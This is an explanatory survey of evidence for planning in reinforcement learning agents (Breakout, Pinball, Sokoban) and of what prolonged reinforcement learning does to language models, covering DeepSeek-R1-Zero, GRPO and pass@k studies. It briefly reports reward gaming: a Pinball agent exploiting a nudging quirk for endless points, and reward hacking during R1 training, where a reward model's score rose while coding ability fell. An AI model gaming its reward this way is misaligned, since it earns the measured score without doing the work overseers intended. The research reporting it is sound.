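Hide-and-seek agents drag ramps to shelters, and in Breakout, DQN digs through one column of bricks until the ball can get behind the wall. Both behaviours look like planning, but "the agent plans" can mean three different things, and each meaning needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves as if it planned | Watch it play the game it trained on, and see whether it gives up rewards for larger ones later or plays better with more time to compute | A myopic agent would make the same moves |
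| The tactic survives changes to the game | Change the game in a way that leaves the tactic just as useful, and let the agent play without further training | The agent still plays competently but drops the tactic |
| The network computes future steps | Read the coming moves from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity | Nothing in the activity predicts the moves, or altering it does not change them |

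An agent can pass one test and fail another. An agent that always steps right passes the first test in the corridor with the coin and the chest, but it fails the second because it walks straight into the coin when the corridor is mirrored. A search program with an outdated map of the corridor computes future steps before every move, as the third claim requires, but still goes the wrong way.

### Saliency maps of the tunnel

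A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of the screen with the most influence on a network's output. Such maps seemed to show that Breakout agents recognise tunnels and value them. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changed:

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

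Here, I is the sequence of frames, I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and u is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes these numbers a lot, the ball is salient. The researchers used the same method to make a second map for the value function.

Their Breakout agent seemed to switch into a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next. In one game, the value function responded to very little on the screen, but twenty frames later it was sensitive to the far left of the wall and stayed so for the next 70 frames. Across checkpoints ten million frames apart, the value function also became sensitive to the upper left corner as training went on. This fits the late shift towards the tunnel that Lapuschkin and colleagues found with another method. However, the policy's map settled on the ball and the paddle,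 so the tunnel may have affected the predicted return more than the choice of move.

Saliency maps can also be evidence against a strategic interpretation. The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained often won with a shot that the computer opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But the map showed that while the agent lined up the shot, it responded to little except the position of its own paddle, and not to the ball. Because the ball and the opponent move completely predictably, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one opponent.

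### Moving the tunnel

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how much saliency maps can prove. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaves. Only three of those claims came with further evidence, and for one of them that evidence was more saliency maps from other runs.

Blurring part of a frame produces an image that could never occur in the game, so the network may respond to it differently than it would in real play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself, using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They started from a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever they put it.

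They first mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which gives the same position with left and right swapped. The saliency did not follow the tunnel in either case. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. They concluded that the agent's sensitivity to the tunnel depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

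One possible reason is that the agent had nearly always dug on the same side. It would then have had little reason during training to distinguish a tunnel from a gap in that corner, just as the mouse whose cheese never moved had no reason to distinguish the cheese from the corner.

The experiment weakens the tunnel story but does not refute it. It used a single agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, rather than DQN. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model "arbitrary" because they were studying explanation methods rather than Breakout. They measured what the agent was sensitive to, but not where it sent the ball.

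In their own results from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. When the researchers falsified the score, the agent played worse, and how much worse depended on how they falsified it, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. This suggests that the saliency map may also change without a change in play. A more direct test would be to mirror the wall and count how often the agent sends the ball into the gap.

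### Easier games, lower scores

Scores measure play more directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that people should find easy to handle, then had trained agents play them without further training. Their collection, HackAtari, contains at least 224 variations of 33 games, made by overwriting values in each game's memory as it runs.

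The researchers tested agents on 17 games, most after 200 million frames of training. The table gives typical scores for PPO and for IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game | Change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All bricks are red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
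| Freeway | Cars on the road stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

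About 130 people also took part, each playing one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. In 13 of the games, people did better on the variation than on the original. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired, or had learned a safe path that did not fit the new maze. IMPALA's score, measured above what a random player would earn, fell by more than half in ten of the same 15 variations. Scores for the other standard methods fell even more.

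The falls have more than one cause. In Breakout, PPO received the screen in greyscale, so a recoloured ball probably had a brightness that was absent from training. An agent that cannot detect the ball will miss it, regardless of what it has learned about tunnels. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, but they still did much worse on most changes to the gameplay.

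Pong is better evidence of a habit. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same project, describes agents that had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When the opponent stood still, they could no longer catch the ball. Saliency maps would not have revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

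In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her joey and earns points on the way by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, she can climb safely, but agents that had learned to earn their points by punching scored almost nothing because their tactic depended on the monkeys being there.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the altered games to see whether the games had become harder to learn. In Pong, agents trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when they faced the lazy opponent, while agents trained against that opponent reached 18.1. Retraining also restored most of the score in one-armed boxing and the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. PPO could learn these altered games, so the fault was in the policies it had learned from the originals. But in Kangaroo without enemies and Donkey Kong without barrels, the new agents also scored zero. Removing the danger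 also removed the easy points, which probably made rewards too rare for the agents to find by chance.

A steep fall in score does not always leave an agent below human level. In the Pong test, the agents scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, about the same as people, who scored −12.2 and had been losing to the original opponent too. IMPALA's average across the altered games was still above that of expert human players.

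The title of the 2025 paper is stronger than its evidence. The agents started from random weights and trained on one game that never varied in these ways. An agent that has only seen moving traffic in Freeway has had no chance to learn what a person already knows, that a parked car is harmless, and more frames of the same traffic would not teach it. The results show that long training on one unchanging game often produces tactics that depend on the game's details. They do not cover agents that learn many games or start from a language model.

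### The pinball agent that ignored its flippers

A tactic can look far-sighted and still depend on a quirk of the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that scored far above human level in Atari's Video Pinball. Their relevance maps showed that after extensive training, the network responded to a few high-scoring switches and ignored the flippers, the levers used to hit the ball.

Recordings of the agent's play showed why. It moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept passing the ball back and forth over the switch to score indefinitely. It controlled the ball only by nudging the table. On a real pinball machine, a few hard nudges cause a tilt, which ends the turn, but the Atari version allows repeated nudges as long as each stays below a threshold.

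Setting up the multiplier before collecting the points is good long-term play under the software's rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues call it a rational choice but point out that it would stop working if a game update prevented excessive nudging. A high score is not enough to tell this agent from one that has learned to play pinball.

### A puzzle that punishes haste

The strongest evidence for the third claim comes from Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the usual set-up, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains another 10 for finishing the puzzle. A myopic agent pushes a box onto the nearest target even if the box then blocks the way to the other targets.

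*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) tested an agent called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on puzzles of this kind. DRC has no simulator of the game, and nobody programmed it to search. But its memory is laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. The best-known version runs the same three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. DRC showed all three of the paper's behavioural marks of planning. It handled unfamiliar puzzles, learned from relatively little data, and made good use of extra thinking time.

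Researchers give the agent thinking time by showing it the opening position several times before it can move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the puzzles it solved only with this extra time, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had to move immediately.

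In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles to test whether the agent needs more time to look further ahead. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the puzzles without extra thinking steps. To reach that level, it needed one extra thinking step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. A fixed habit of avoiding corridor mouths would not produce this pattern.

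The agent also gains thinking time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They then trained versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions stood still for much of the time they would otherwise have spent circling. Circling therefore meets the test for strategic behaviour, because the agent gives up a little reward for a better chance of finishing the puzzle.

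### Reading the plan

We would expect planning to produce behaviour like this, but learned rules of thumb might produce it too. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for evidence that it forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its moves.

They began with probes, small models trained to detect a chosen concept in the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the memory held for that square, and had 160 adjustable weights (32 for each of five possible answers). Such a small model can hardly solve a Sokoban puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given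 the picture of the board instead of the memory, so the network must have computed much of the information they used.

In a similar experiment on harder puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent also revised its routes. If it had assigned two boxes to the same target, it often reassigned one a few ticks later. If the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, it found a way round. It even planned routes on boards where its own character was missing, although it sometimes lost these plans for reasons the researchers could not explain.

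### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the decisive test is to alter the plan. Bush and colleagues did this by adding the pattern w that a probe had learned for a particular answer to the memory g at one square:

g′ = g + w

Researchers built 200 puzzles in which a short path and a long path both lead to the boxes. Without intervention, the agent takes the short path. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. The agent then took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the method worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked in at most about a third of cases.

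The same technique can also improve play. In another 200 puzzles, a hasty push would block a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without thinking time. It began to solve them when the researchers edited its memory to include either a step into the corridor or a push that moved the first box out of the way.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard puzzles, changing the planned direction of a box at individual steps. The box moved in the direction the researchers chose 49% of the time. The agent tended to refuse pushes that would have trapped the box, and the figure rose to 83% when the researchers counted a success in any of the three alternative directions. Changing the agent's own planned movements worked much less often, at 7% and 21% on the same two measures, so the agent seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go. Once the researchers stopped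 interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to particular weights. The network's memory holds 96 numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of these numbers across all the squares. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which hold parts of planned paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will later move right. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%.

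The network builds a route in the following way.

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. At each tick, a set of weights extends every route by a square or more, in the direction of its channel. Other weights let a route turn, but they are weaker, so the network prefers to go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which frees the network to try another.
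4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers tested the last step on a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 puzzle after training only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different seeds.

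The weights that extend a route encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a model of the game. The agent learned this through model-free training, a term that describes the training method and does not rule out that the network learns a model of its own.

Whether the process counts as search is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They tentatively concluded that DRC does not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan in the network. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that runs from both ends at once. The 2025 paper reports competing routes and a mechanism that selects one, which is closer to the 2024 definition. But the network does not add up the steps in each route. It usually picks the shorter route because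 that one connects a box to a target first.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps during the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training steps, and trained new probes for each one. Most of the agent's ability to represent future moves appeared within this period, and the remaining 200 million steps improved it only slightly. The benefit from extra thinking steps appeared in the same period. Checkpoints with clearer plans gained more from these steps, as one would expect if the agent uses them to improve its plan.

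Taufeeque and colleagues found similar timing in their own copy of the agent. Most of the gain from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The gain grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard puzzles. On medium puzzles it slowly shrank, perhaps because the agent had become better at judging when it needed to think.

So in this case, planning appeared without very long training. Two features of the set-up may have helped. The memory has the same layout as the board, so a route can spread from one square to the next. The training set that Taufeeque and colleagues used also contains 900,000 different puzzles, so a habit that fits only one layout brings little reward. Such a habit can be more useful in Breakout, which always starts with the same wall.

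Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### What each view has to show

Someone who considers the tunnel strategic can reply that the altered games are irrelevant, because the agent trained on one version of Breakout, and in that version digging helps the agent many decisions later. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the late shift of attention to the tunnel as "the unfolding of strategic behavior". The definition of strategic behaviour used here supports this reply, because it concerns why an agent acts as it does in a given game. A chess player's prepared openings are strategic even though they would be useless from a different starting position.

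To show that an agent is planning when it digs a tunnel in Breakout, researchers need evidence that the later payoff produces the behaviour. They could train new agents on a version of the game in which the wall reaches the ceiling, so that a tunnel leads nowhere. If these agents still dug at the side, the space behind the wall would not be the reason.

Someone who thinks tunnelling is a habit has to show that the agent drops the tactic where it would still work, while keeping the rest of its skill. Mirroring the wall, so that the gap is on the other side, could show this. If the agent still returned the ball as reliably as before but sent it into the gap no more often than chance, it would have learned to aim at a particular place rather than to use a tunnel wherever there is one. Recolouring the ball cannot show this, because it disrupts everything the agent does.

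Showing that an agent plans requires evidence from inside its network, which researchers have found for the Sokoban agent. That agent's skill carries over only partly to unfamiliar boards. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output layer to let it play on boards of any size, it solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were more than 10 squares long in both directions. It failed simple zigzag puzzles on boards of 16 by 16 or more, however long it had to compute. To show that DQN also plans, researchers would have to find representations of upcoming shots in its network and change where the ball goes by altering them.

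## What longer reinforcement learning does to language models

Most of the agents described so far started training with random weights. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning as a base model, which has already been pretrained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including many worked solutions to problems. If the model then adopts a new tactic during reinforcement learning, it may have discovered the tactic by trial and error, as DQN discovered the tunnel, or it may have learned it from the text and begun to use it more often.

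The basic terms of reinforcement learning also apply to language models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token, a word or part of a word, as one action. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an episode is one complete answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), no token receives a reward until a program has checked the final answer. The reward is usually not discounted, so a correct answer counts as much for the first token as for the last, though they may be thousands of tokens apart.

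Breakout has four actions, while a language model chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens at every step. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model starting from scratch would almost never find a reward among so many possibilities, so it depends on pretraining to produce sensible answers. But they suspect that pretraining also limits what the model can discover, because nearly everything it tries resembles what it would have written anyway.

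### One step of group relative policy optimisation

Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. One training step works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question.
2. A program gives each answer a score r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation, where both statistics come from the group.
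4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

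GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not the token helped. DQN passes value back from one state to the one before it, but GRPO has no value function and relies on comparing many answers to identify which choices matter. Clipping limits how much a single step can change the policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, once the probability of a token in a correct answer has risen from 10% to 12%, raising it further no longer improves GRPO's objective. Some versions also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

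### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The effect of longer training on language models became a prominent question with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion weights, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the required format.

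Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, and took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On another set of mathematics problems, its accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

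As training continued, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. Ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake", "check" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one answer, an intermediate version of the model stopped in the middle of some algebra, wrote that this was "an aha moment" and started again.

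The surge in "wait" came at almost the same time as a change to the training setup. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The run therefore doesn't show that longer training alone would have produced the surge. Longer answers also have room for more words of every kind.

Some of the growth in answer length may come from the algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets only a quarter as much correction per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, even when the extra text doesn't help. When the researchers removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer, and the model reasoned just as well.

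Longer training can also encourage unwanted behaviour. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. In a separate test with a smaller model, this mixing got worse during training unless the team rewarded the model for keeping to one language. While developing the later model R1, the team also trained with a reward model, a network that scores answers for helpfulness. The score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

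### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. Before that training, the model already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" and sometimes went back to check for errors. Reinforcement learning made this self-checking more common, but R1-Zero's answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

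*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many openly available models. OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights, has public checkpoints from every stage of training. Its developers added a stage called mid-training, in which they continued pretraining on selected material that included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Stage of OLMo-3 | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
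|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word first appeared with mid-training, and reinforcement learning then made it much more common. This increase depended on the reinforcement learning method, because Kou and colleagues' own version of GRPO did not make the word more common when applied to the same base model.

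In 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", the median gain in accuracy was 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. In the other run, a small Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba began to write it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. So a model can improve a great deal while hardly ever writing "wait", and the word's frequency is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

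Reinforcement learning may still change how a model uses a habit it already has. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error and recorded whether it soon wrote "wait" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, the model was better at distinguishing solutions with the error from those without it, but it also wrote these words more often when no error had been inserted.

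Large gains in accuracy can be misleading when the starting score depends on the prompt. Kou and colleagues measured a rise from 16.9% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Liu, Chen and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model without reinforcement learning, by giving it the question with no surrounding instructions. With the instructions DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the base model scored zero. Much of the apparent gain in such experiments may therefore come from learning to respond properly to a particular prompt.

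### Counting the problems a model can solve

To find out whether training adds abilities, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

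Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 has fallen from 96% to 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR did better at small k, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

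They also followed a single run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows results on 821 problems that were not in the training set.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so the extra training mainly helped with problems the model had already been trained on.

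On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version another team had trained with GRPO solved 19, all among those 23. A model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

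One study concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not create fundamentally new ways of reasoning. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at every k tested.

The main difficulty with this conclusion is that it credits a model with an ability if it succeeds just once in many attempts. A base model that solves a problem three times in 1,000 attempts has a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256. By the same standard, the untrained agent in Craftax could already enter the dungeon, since it did so by accident in 0.4% of episodes and would have a 64% chance of getting there at least once in 256. Yet few people would say that training taught it nothing about reaching the dungeon. Pass@k at large k shows which solutions a model can find occasionally,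 which determines what reinforcement learning can reinforce. It is less informative about what the model can do in one attempt.

### Training for thousands of steps

A run of 450 steps is short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model. The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Its developers reported that the model learned to solve puzzles on which the base model did badly.

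*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL with its base model on puzzles that involve colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. With 15 points, the base model solved 10% of the puzzles on the first attempt and all of them within 512 attempts, while ProRL solved all of them on the first attempt, so training made an existing ability reliable. With 20 points, the base model solved none within two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt and 98% within two. This looks more like a new ability, but the base model might occasionally succeed if given more than two attempts.

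*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained with a later version of ProRL on 16 answers per question stopped improving after 3,000 steps and then got worse at mathematics. When the researchers resumed training from the 3,000-step checkpoint with 512 answers per question, the model started to improve again.

Their explanation is that making some answers more probable must make others less probable, and these can include correct answers that the model happened not to try. In their analysis of a single choice between tokens, a token with probability p contributes an average of p²(1 − p)ᴺ to the part of the update that can cause this loss, where N is the number of attempts. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being absent from 16 attempts, but only a 0.6% chance with 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, some lost probability when the groups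 of attempts were small, but none did when the groups were very large.

This could also explain part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed with eight attempts per question. When they raised the number to 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still scored higher. A plateau as training continues may therefore result from too few attempts per question, although using 512 attempts requires 32 times as many answers in each step.

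### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for tasks that the base model almost always failed. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern of colours.

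The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already had some training after pretraining. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was below roughly 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed all the tests. From that checkpoint, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, which had failed earlier. This time the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term from supervised learning for a sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

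The model still had some successes during the plateau. It wrote 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so even a pass rate of one in 1,000 would have given training about 346 successes to reinforce. The partial credit probably mattered because it made complete solutions just common enough for GRPO to reinforce them.

Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target family. The model nearly mastered that family after training on puzzles about matching more complex patterns, but not after training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number. Its success rate on a harder family stayed at zero even with partial credit.

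The model had almost certainly learned about pattern matching from text, and reinforcement learning trained it to apply this in an unfamiliar language. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how new its parts have to be. In a second experiment, the team trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It reached 60% to 70% on combinations of features it had practised only separately, but stayed near zero on special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as balls whose paths repeat perfectly.

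### Routine steps before planning

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two overlapping phases in the training of eight models. The models first became reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic and substitution. Later, they used a growing variety of phrases that direct the solution, such as "let's try a different approach".

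The researchers found these phrases by collecting strings of three to five words from successful solutions and grouping those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that occurred in the most solutions, and counted every token in such a phrase as a planning token and all others as execution tokens. Early in training, the models quickly became more certain about execution tokens. That certainty then levelled off, while planning phrases became more varied and answers became longer and more accurate.

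The measure of variety here is entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. If four phrases are equally common, the entropy is 1.39. If one phrase makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Routine skills may come first for the same reason that the Breakout agent learned to return the ball before it learned to tunnel. A good plan seldom earns a reward until the model can carry out each step reliably. Consistent with this, the first phase was short or absent in stronger models, which could already carry out routine steps reliably.

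A planning phrase is weaker evidence of planning than the routes found in the Sokoban network. A model can write that it will try another approach and then repeat the old one, and longer answers may contain more varied phrases for reasons other than planning. Wang and colleagues got better results than standard GRPO by strengthening the learning signal on planning tokens, which suggests these tokens matter for learning. They did not test whether changing a phrase changes the rest of the solution in the way the phrase implies.

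### A jump in entropy without a jump in skill

Entropy can also measure how uncertain a model's choice of the next token is. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, found that this entropy dropped sharply early in reinforcement learning and then stayed low, while the reward rose more and more slowly. A model with low entropy writes much the same answer each time, so its attempts at a question tend to be all correct or all wrong. GRPO and similar methods then have no differences in reward to learn from.

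The researchers paused reinforcement learning at this point and trained the model to imitate a slightly more random version of itself. They raised each token's probability to the power 1/1.2 and rescaled the results so they added up to one. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the second rises to about 2.1%.

Entropy increased slowly for several steps, then rose sharply at around step 9 or 10. The model's answers also began to diverge from its most likely answer sooner, after about 50 tokens instead of 57. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to sample continuations it had almost never sampled before, which led to less familiar text where its predictions were less certain.

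Accuracy stayed about the same throughout, and the jump occurred while the model was being trained to imitate its own outputs, with no reward involved. It is not a case of reinforcement learning discovering a strategy, but it did make further reinforcement learning more effective. The larger of two models averaged 36.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.3% for the standard method.

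### Where the dispute stands

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Yue and colleagues showed that several common methods made models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. Sun and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because ordinary GRPO failed on their puzzles too. But their success with partial credit is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve problems its base version can't solve in a realistic number of attempts.

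Results from 2026 suggest that the choice of training problems matters as much as the number of steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. The teacher may supply information that the base model lacks, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have raised both scores. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts plateaus when the gaps in difficulty are too wide. They also cite a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues in which training helped most on problems just above the model's current level.

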